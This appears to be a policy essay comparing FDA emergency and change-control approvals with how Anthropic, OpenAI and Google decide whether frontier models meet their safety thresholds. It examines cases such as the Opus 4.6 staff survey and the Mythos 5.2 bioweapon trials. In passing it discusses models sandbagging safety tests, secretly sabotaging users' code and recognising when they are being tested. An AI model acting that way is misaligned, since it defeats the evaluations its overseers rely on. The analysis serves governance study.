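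In an emergency, there may be plenty of patients to study but no time to gather the usual evidence. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can declare that circumstances justify emergency authorisations, and the FDA then considers individual products. According to FDLI's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), the agency needs only to conclude that it is reasonable to believe a product "may be effective", that the benefits outweigh the risks, and that there is no adequate approved alternative. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) quote the FDA's 2017 guidance, which states that this standard requires a lower level of evidence than the ordinary one.

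As in the hospital's flu outbreak, the need for the product affects the decision to permit it but not what anyone knows about it.

COVID-19 led to far more of these authorisations than any earlier emergency. The declaration for diagnostic tests took effect on 4 February 2020, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*, and declarations for respirators and for other medical devices followed on 2 and 24 March. On 29 June 2026 the Secretary determined that the circumstances no longer justified these declarations. They and the remaining device authorisations end on 26 December 2026, according to FDA's *FAQs Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) Medical Devices During COVID-19 Pandemic*.

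Manufacturers had 180 days' notice, which helps hospitals that still depend on their products. A company that wants to keep selling a test after that period will need another legal route, presumably one that requires better evidence.

It is harder to say whether nearly seven years was too long. New variants and waves of infection kept changing the need for tests, and an authorisation that expired after six months might have removed a useful test during a bad winter. But seven years is long enough to run almost any study of a diagnostic test, and an end date that depends on the emergency puts little pressure on a manufacturer to collect the missing evidence. The FDA can attach conditions to an authorisation, and requiring a specific study by a specific date would supply much of that pressure.

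### What the emergency tests had shown

Itay Moshkovits and Daniel Shepshelovich looked at the evidence behind 393 products the FDA had authorised for COVID-19. FDAnews' *Most COVID-19-Related EUAs Lack Strong Supporting Evidence, JAMA Article Says* reports that 329 of them were diagnostic tests, 54 were other medical devices and 10 were drugs or vaccines. For 254 of the diagnostic tests, or 77%, the main evidence was a comparison with tests the FDA had already authorised. Another 47 relied on laboratory studies.

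Moshkovits and Shepshelovich accepted that it had been reasonable to authorise the tests. But they objected that nobody had compared them with a reliable standard for who was infected, so the tests' error rates were known only approximately.

Small errors in that approximation can have large effects. Suppose 10,000 people take a test, and it detects 450 of the 500 who are infected. If it also gives a false alarm for 5% of the others, there are 475 false positives, and a person with a positive result has only a 49% chance of being infected. If the false alarm rate is 1%, there are 95 false positives and the chance is 83%. A doctor who doesn't know which rate is correct can't tell how much to trust a positive result.

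Comparing a new test with an existing one leaves this kind of uncertainty in place and can increase it. Suppose test A is right 95% of the time, test B agrees with A 95% of the time, and test C agrees with B 95% of the time. If each new disagreement is unrelated to the earlier mistakes, B is right about 90.5% of the time and C about 86%. But C could also be more accurate than A, because the newer test may have been right in some of the disagreements. The agreement figures alone can't show whether C is better or worse than A, and both B and C could be described as having "95% agreement with an authorised test".

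The ban on using humanitarian devices as predicates guards against a similar problem. A strict ban on comparisons might have been impractical in the early months of a new disease, because there was little besides the first tests to compare new ones with. A later study against a reliable standard could have ended the reliance on those comparisons. Even if the study covered only a few widely used tests, doctors would have learned something about all the tests that other companies had compared with them.

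The emergency label helps by showing laboratories that the FDA has not approved the test in the ordinary way. But the warning may not reach the person who most needs it, such as a patient who gets a "positive" result by text message and never sees the box. If the hospital allowed its drug-order system to be used on the ward under a similar status, the warning would do more good on the screen where doctors confirm each order than in a file in the director's office.

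### Approving an AI update before anyone has built it

AI software creates another timing problem because its developers often want to change it after it goes on sale. The ordinary American rules usually require manufacturers to make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is reasonable for a pacemaker that gets a new battery every few years, but it would be slow for a model that a supplier wants to retrain every three months, and the delay might keep an improvement from patients.

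In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect patients. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one, as long as it follows the plan.

When the FDA approves a version of the software that doesn't exist yet, its permission depends on evidence the supplier must still produce. Suppose the supplier's plan allows it to retrain the model that drafts the orders on the hospital's recent records. Each new version has to draft 1,000 orders for past patients, chosen by people who didn't train the model, with no more than 5 wrong doses. The supplier may release a version that makes 3 mistakes, but the plan doesn't permit it to release one that makes 12, so it would have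 to keep the old version on the ward.

The hospital director who signs on Monday and gives the engineers thirty days to run the test similarly grants approval before the evidence exists. But patients on the director's ward use the system during those thirty days, while the supplier's plan puts the test before any patient uses the new version. Using a system before the evidence exists matters much more than approving it before then.

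The plan has to name the tests in advance because the reviewers can't inspect the future model. They can only judge whether a model that passed those tests would be safe enough. If the plan said only that the supplier would "test each version appropriately", the reviewers would be trusting the supplier's later judgement, and the supplier could choose an easier test whenever a new version did badly. The plan also has to limit the changes, because a test on adult patients would be little use if the supplier retrained the model to prescribe for children.

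Even a well-chosen test can wear out. With the 299 trials of the dose check, a version that misses 1 over-limit order in 100 has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the supplier produced 20 such versions and tried them one after another, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

This could happen even if the supplier were honest. Its engineers might keep adjusting the software until it passed. They might also learn which cases were in the test and tune the software to those, so that each pass provided less evidence than the last. A careful plan would require fresh test cases, a record of every failed attempt, and a return to the FDA after a certain number of failures.

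## What do frontier AI developers' policies let executives and boards decide?

The FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, but frontier AI developers mostly write their own safety policies, and their own executives decide whether a model has met them. Three of these policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models. All three deal with extreme harms, such as a model helping terrorists make a biological weapon.

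An executive who signs under one of these policies might be giving permission, judging evidence or replacing it. Giving permission, as the hospital director did by signing on Monday, doesn't change the evidence. Judging evidence means concluding whether the tests and arguments support a claim, which somebody has to do in any safety case. Replacing evidence means relying on an approval, or a fact about something else, where evidence for the claim is needed.

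### Who decides

At Anthropic, internal experts write a Risk Report every three to six months on what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. After approving the report, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors.

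The same two people therefore judge the evidence and accept the risk. Their approval alone wouldn't show whether they found the evidence strong, or found it weak and went ahead because of the benefits. The report makes this clearer, because it must include an assessment of the remaining risk and a separate explanation of why the benefits justify it.

OpenAI divides the work more clearly between advisers and the chief executive. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This rule is reasonable because a group that never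 finished its review could otherwise block every release, but it applies even when the group is not causing a delay. If the chief executive decides alone, a model can be approved without a finding from the group that its safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, and this is the only explicit power of reversal in the three policies. This power works best when OpenAI runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off. If OpenAI has published the model for anyone to download, the board can't get the copies back.

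Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming an official or committee. This function must also review a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but outsiders can't tell who signs, so they can't judge how selective the signer is.

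| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence | Internal experts, then the chief executive and RSO | The Safety Advisory Group, then the chief executive or a designee | An unnamed governance function |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The chief executive and RSO, plus the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The chief executive or a designee | The same governance function |
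| Who can overrule | The policy has no procedure for this | The board | Not specified |
| What happens when evidence is missing | Colleagues point out the gap, and the chief executive and RSO decide whether the assessment is still adequate | The group can ask for more tests, but the chief executive can decide without it | More analysis as appropriate, though some small releases can skip the capability assessment |

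### When a test is missing or inconclusive

OpenAI's advisory group can recommend release, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. Further evaluation is the right response to a problem like the hospital's missing test, but the group can only recommend it and must try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

OpenAI is stricter about some gaps. If a model may be deliberately doing badly on a safety test (sandbagging), testers must either find a way round the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for its capabilities. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, such as the ability to improve itself without human researchers, OpenAI plans to halt the model's development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An executive presumably can't bypass that halt through the ordinary acceptance of residual risk, although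 the power to make "all final decisions" leaves some doubt.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets European and Californian law. According to the framework, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This resembles the American weapons rule that records unfinished software work as a higher risk. If OpenAI has not finished a trial of whether a model helps novices make a weapon, it assumes the model does and adds the stronger safeguards. The burden of those safeguards gives the company a reason to finish the trial.

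However, OpenAI describes this as an example of what it has done, not as a rule. An executive who released the next uncertain model without the extra safeguards would not clearly be breaking a promise. The precaution also does not close the gap, and the added safeguards need their own tests.

### Google's exception for trusted testers

Google normally assesses a new model's dangerous capabilities before anyone outside the company uses it. A footnote in its policy allows an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. The governance function has to determine that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a dangerous level. If a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, that determination includes a safety case.

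This looks like a signature in place of a test, but the reasoning behind it can be sound. A rough formula for the expected number of people who use a model to attempt serious harm is

c × N × m

where c is the probability that the model is capable of helping, N is the number of users and m is the chance that any one of them would try. Without an assessment, nobody knows c, so the cautious choice is to set it to 1. With 50 testers and an m of 1 in 100,000, the expected number is at most 0.0005, or roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of a single attempt. That might be acceptable whatever the model can do.

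The same sum for 10 million members of the public gives up to 100 attempts, so whether c is 1 or close to 0 matters enormously. The exception therefore permits only the small trial. It would replace evidence if someone later cited the trial as a reason to skip the assessment before a public release. The small figure for m also needs evidence, such as a record of how Google vetted the testers. The sum leaves out the chance that someone steals the model. The footnote sets no maximum number of testers and no end date, though both would be easy to add.

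Google also repeats the full assessment only if a new version is materially more capable and the company believes that this could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. It compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so many small improvements can add up and trigger another. This avoids chained comparisons like those manufacturers used for the COVID-19 tests.

### Security by comparison

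A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can strip out its safeguards. Google therefore recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 2+ for most misuse risks and level 4 for a model that could fully automate a team of AI researchers.

A model can also qualify if Google "otherwise" assesses its security as adequate. Google cites, for example, security that matches or exceeds that of similar models. It can also accept weaker security if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

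If Google's engineers had an unusual design that protected the weights as well as level 3 would, accepting it would be an ordinary judgement about evidence. Accepting security because it matches other companies' is different, because it uses competitors' practice in place of evidence about security. If five developers protect their models at level 2 when level 3 is recommended, a sixth can qualify by matching them, although nobody has shown that level 2 stops the likely thieves.

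Google reasonably explains that it wants this route because stronger security achieves little if criminals can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. That could justify spending less on security, but the weights would be just as easy to steal. Likewise, the benefits of publishing a model may be a good reason to permit publication. But Google's wording makes that permission part of a finding that the model poses "an acceptable level of residual risk", so a reader could mistake a decision based on benefits for a finding about how dangerous the model is.

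### The argument from marginal risk

Google's comparison is one form of a wider argument about marginal risk, the risk a developer's system adds to what other developers' systems already impose. Suppose six companies offer equally capable models with no safeguards, and there is a 5% chance this year that someone uses one of them for a terrible attack. If any one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another. Each company could truthfully claim that its marginal risk was zero, although withdrawing all six models would remove the entire 5% risk.

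A model can therefore add little risk and still be unsafe. Evidence that it adds little risk doesn't raise the assurance level of the claim that it is safe. That evidence can still matter to the decision, because a company that withdraws alone may lose a lot of money without protecting anyone.

| | When marginal risk can count | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The risk from the whole industry's systems is high, and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead | A published comparison with competitors, an account of the benefits and of the company's efforts to warn the public and seek regulation; board and trust approval if the argument plays a major role |
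| OpenAI | It can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | No meaningful increase in overall risk, a public acknowledgement, and safeguards that stay more protective than the other developer's |
| Google | Whenever it weighs the remaining risk of misuse | None specific to marginal risk |

OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards are the strictest, because the company needs evidence about the other developer and must keep its own safeguards more protective than that developer's. But if the other developer releases a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the second condition with very weak ones. OpenAI's advisory group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in its ordinary reviews, so marginal risk can influence a recommendation even when OpenAI has not formally lowered a requirement.

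At Anthropic, more people review the argument before the decision. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. The board and the trust might refuse a report that the chief executive wanted to approve, but their approval adds no tests. It is unclear how firm a check the trust would be. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

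Anthropic's promises of restraint can weaken when it lacks evidence about competitors. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon match those models can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It then has to use its best judgement, and an executive who isn't sure what competitors are doing may have no duty to wait.

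### When outsiders must look

Anthropic requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the RSO, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions are significant. The trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers.

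Deciding whether the capability condition is met can require a fine judgement. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, grows 9-fold in a normal year, so it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's August report. At that pace, computing power would grow about 76-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

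According to Zinner, Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026 that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not consider its newest model to have met the threshold. The review requirement depends on a report that covers a model meeting the threshold, so the November determination may not trigger it. Anthropic could remove the doubt by applying the requirement to the next report anyway.

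Even a compulsory review doesn't delay a release. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive and RSO will usually have approved the report by then. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't veto the decision. Anthropic hopes reviews will eventually finish before the board and trust consider the report, which would let the findings influence them.

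Anthropic has also invited reviews before the requirement applied, on varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing. METR had much greater access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

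That may be a fair reason, but it means readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument. METR's word deserves more weight than an executive's here because its staff examined the data and don't profit from the answer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

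About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The review excludes "substantive outcomes", so the company could pass with a poor risk assessment if the right experts drafted it, the right colleagues commented on it and the right executives approved it. Like an audit of the 737 MAX's certification, the review would show whether people carried out the process but not whether they understood the system.

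### European and Californian law

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter asks a company to define measurable levels of risk, based on what its models can do, and to justify how it will decide which risks are acceptable. The company must include a safety margin for uncertainty. Suppose it sets the limit at a model that helps novices complete 60 of 100 laboratory tasks, with a margin of 15 tasks. A model that helps them complete 50 then counts as over the limit. Less precise tests need a wider margin, so weaker evidence makes a model harder to approve.

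Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to take steps such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, and assess the risks again. An executive can't just accept a risk the company has found unacceptable. But the company chooses the criteria and makes the determination, so a lenient company can still call a large risk acceptable.

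OpenAI's governance framework follows this pattern. OpenAI won't deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It also records why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would make that reasoning fail, which is a useful habit for any sign-off. On who decides, the framework refers back to the appendix that lets the chief executive accept residual risk. Together, the two documents seem to let the chief executive accept risks only within the limits, but also make the final decision on whether a risk is within them. In Europe, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee these risks.

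California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments publicly and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no limit on how much risk a model may pose, and the state doesn't approve models before release. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

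This should make published promises more reliable, but it may also encourage companies to write vague ones. Proving that a company failed to reach a stated security level would be much easier for a prosecutor than proving that it was wrong to "otherwise assess" its security as adequate.

The laws also cover smaller disasters than some company policies do. OpenAI's governance framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would meet only the governance framework's threshold.

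### What each provision does to the evidence

| Provision | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and RSO find a risk assessment adequate | Judgement about evidence | They decide whether the report supports its conclusions |
| Anthropic's board and trust approve a report that relies on marginal risk | Permission | More people agree to go ahead, with the same evidence |
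| OpenAI's advisory group finds the safeguards sufficient | Judgement about evidence | It reviews the test results and their limits |
| OpenAI's chief executive accepts residual risk, with or without the group | Permission | The acceptance adds no test or analysis |
| OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed because it can't rule this out | Judgement about evidence | The gap stays visible and leads to stronger safeguards |
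| Google's governance function reviews a safety case and allows release | Judgement, then permission | One body does both |
| Google skips a capability assessment for trusted testers | Permission | The argument assumes the worst about the model |
| Google accepts security that matches other developers' | Replacement | Competitors' practice stands in for evidence that the security works |
| Google accepts weaker security because publication is beneficial | Permission | Benefits don't make the weights harder to steal |
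| The EU Code's Measure 4.1 | Judgement about evidence | The company applies criteria that it has justified |
| The EU Code's Measure 4.2 | Permission | It depends on the judgement under Measure 4.1 |
| SB 53's disclosure duties | None of the three | They show outsiders what the company decided |

One approval often covers both a judgement about the evidence and permission to proceed. This is a bigger danger than an executive's signature openly replacing a test result, which none of these provisions allows. If OpenAI's chief executive releases a model after the advisory group has asked for more tests, the chief executive might think the existing tests are enough, or might know they aren't and decide to go ahead anyway. The first view can be checked against the evidence, but the second leaves a gap in the evidence that somebody still needs to fill.

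### Why developers want this discretion

Developers point out that the tests are immature. Google expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing, and Anthropic can't yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A rigid rule based on a bad test could block a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. That is a strong argument for letting experts judge the evidence, but a poor one for treating their approval as a substitute for better tests, because immature tests are a reason for less confidence.

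Competition is the other main reason. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. Google similarly expects some safeguards to do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. These arguments are about whether to proceed, and they could be right even if the evidence of safety is poor.

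GovAI welcomes Anthropic's reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company discloses about itself. It worries that other developers will use Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also thinks a company should admit its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow. That seems right, provided the company also admits how much the missing evidence matters.

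Amodei wants laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded outside evaluators. Such laws could let executives keep the decision to proceed but give them less control over the evidence. Executives can also use their present discretion to be more cautious than their policies require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company's policy allows such a pause and requires no particular evidence before releases resume.

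## Where has judgement filled gaps in the evidence at AI developers?

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of a junior researcher. Most of the tests it had built for this purpose had become too easy to settle the question. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer concluded, largely from staff impressions, that the model couldn't. They were probably right, but some of the evidence that persuaded an outside reviewer arrived only after the release.

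### The tests that Opus 4.6 outgrew

At the time, a model crossed the threshold in Anthropic's policy if it could fully automate the job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. For such a model, Anthropic needed strong security, which it already had, and a written argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Anthropic's "rule-out" tests could settle the question in only one direction. A model that did badly on them clearly couldn't do a researcher's job. A model that did well might still be unable to, because a researcher's projects are longer and messier than the test tasks. Anthropic reported these results, among others, in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model:

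| Task | Score that ended the rule-out | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code used in AI | 100 times faster | 190 times at best, or 427 with an experimental scaffold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of the complex tests | 66% |
| A separate set of scaled-down research tasks | 0.6 | 0.61 |

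A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it plan and retry. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604 on the last set, so even before Opus 4.6 arrived, those tasks could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic retired the suite that contained the first three tasks because it no longer provided useful rule-out evidence. In Srivastava's terms, the claim that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold had become unresolved.

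Anthropic also looked at how its own staff used Opus 4.6 and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed, although a new researcher would have found them straightforward. That counts against full automation, but Anthropic wrote that its conclusion rested mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey.

Anthropic used Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software that ran the model's own tests and to analyse the results. It didn't think this created a significant risk, partly because it had found no dangerous goals in the model, but it warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. If an assurance level depends on independent checking, a test should count for less when the system being tested helped to prepare it.

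### Sixteen colleagues

Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their area. Eleven thought this unlikely even with three months of improvements to the scaffold and tools. Three thought it likely with those improvements, and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more worrying answers. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic therefore stated in the system card that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate the job.

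The survey had some merits. Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles, whereas earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of Claude. Respondents also gave reasons that others could check, writing that the model lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large bodies of code. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity were less reassuring, ranging from 30% to 700%.

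METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, criticises the survey. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so 16 respondents who each put the chance at 40% would all have given reassuring answers. Staff also read on the form that the survey was a main input to the decision on the threshold, and were asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to underrate the model.

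The follow-up was also one-sided, because nobody contacted the eleven respondents who had given reassuring answers. If two of them had also misread the threshold, thinking it harder to reach than it was, the final count would have missed any change of mind. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also learned that one of the other five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one hadn't said.

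The executives hadn't set a pass mark for the survey either. Anthropic expected a model above the threshold to receive many affirmative answers across most of its research areas. That was sensible, but it left open whether 5 out of 16 would have been many. By contrast, a device manufacturer under ISO 14971 has to set its criteria before it sees the result.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through automated research was very low. It didn't think the report had shown this, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. Its own evaluations helped persuade it, as did months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

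Later evidence supported the executives, but part of it came from letting the public use the model, which is a poor way to find out about a catastrophic capability. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz reacted to the reliance on a staff survey with "Yikes", though he considered every other developer's system worse. He thought the release was correct but doubted that the same process would reliably get the right answer for the next major model.

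### Treating doubt as a yes

Anthropic had anticipated this problem when it launched Opus 4.5. It promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it wouldn't have to rely solely on subjective assessments of capability. Such a report examines whether a model might secretly undermine the people using it, for example by planting flaws in their code. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. It cut some passages from the public version, but gave its internal stress-testing team and technical staff access to them and planned to show them to some outside reviewers.

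The sabotage report probably did more for safety than the survey did. If the executives had decided that Opus 4.6 was over the threshold, the policy would have required security that Anthropic already had and an argument about harmful goals, which the sabotage report was meant to provide. That decision would therefore have changed little in practice.

The difference was larger in the written record, because "does not cross the threshold" looks like a finding about the model. Anthropic would have described the evidence better, and lost almost nothing, by saying that it couldn't rule the threshold out and had therefore done the extra work.

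In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI has likewise treated models as having High capability when it couldn't rule this out.

The filters used as a precaution block some legitimate requests as well as dangerous ones. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent an attack that does $100 billion of damage. They are worth having if the yearly chance of that attack is above 1 in 2,000, and a developer that can't rule out the capability will struggle to show that the chance is lower. Safeguards become harder to justify as they get more expensive.

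### The shortfalls of 2024

Anthropic's policy was a year old when the company reviewed its own compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy's requirements:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, because staff wanted more time to draw out the model's abilities.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with others it thought better, although the policy arguably required an amendment first.
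- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason in steps or keeping the best of several attempts.
- In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold scaling buffer that the policy called for, a margin to cover the growth of models between tests. Staff relied on observation and rough predictions.

The three days hardly matter, and the delay probably improved the tests. The missing techniques are more serious. If a model solves a hard task on 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

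1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

A tester who gives a model one attempt at a task could conclude that it usually fails, even though a determined user who kept trying would usually succeed. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps systematically. It judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

After a three-day delay in testing, Anthropic changed its policy to extend the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that rushed testing gives worse results. It also acknowledged in the new policy that current methods couldn't produce confident predictions for the buffer. Both changes are defensible, and a company that never disclosed its shortfalls would look more compliant than Anthropic does. But with a longer interval, each result has to cover more months of changes to the models, and the people who relaxed the requirement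 were the ones who had missed it.

### From "very low" to "low"

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible". It argued that ordinary training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, that an assessment had found none, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals, and that its ability to act on them was limited. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz found the last two points convincing for Opus 4.6, but warned that they depend on the model's weaknesses and so will fail as models improve.

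By September Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing its August report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument into eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely". They concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the new models, and tests of the models themselves.

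Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) that a model has no hidden misalignment, and each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. Four independent pieces raise the odds to 324 to 1, or 99.7%. If a shared flaw makes the four pieces worth no more than one, the odds rise only to 12 to 1, or about 92%.

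One limitation Anthropic lists for its assessment is that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes. This would weaken both the tests of the new models and the reassuring experience with the old ones. The August report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude might well catch mistakes, but it can't independently assess whether Claude models are trustworthy.

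### Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons

Anthropic's judgements about biological weapons became less certain during 2026. Its policy has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for help with novel ones. When it released Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help a well-resourced attacker.

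Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reaches the same conclusion with some uncertainty. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives a more specific reason for staying below CB-2. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. A reviewer of the next model can check whether it still has those weaknesses.

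Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic tested it by giving teams of experts two design problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

- Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4.
- In the virus exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth exercise, 14 of 16 said so.
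- No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model still made pervasive errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new a small variation was.

Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies the model made the work about seven times faster. The low feasibility scores suggest that much of this work wouldn't have succeeded in a laboratory. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the speedup or the low feasibility scores matter more.

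Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it, and he asked for clarity. He summarised the method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", and conceded that this usually leads to good decisions. He expects some model to make a sudden jump eventually, and isn't convinced that these exercises will reveal it in advance.

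His request would be easy to meet. If Anthropic announced that a feasibility score of 5 would put a model over CB-2, a score of 3 would be real evidence that the model was below it. Without such a threshold, a company can find a reason to call each small increase insufficient, even if the increases eventually add up to a dangerous model.

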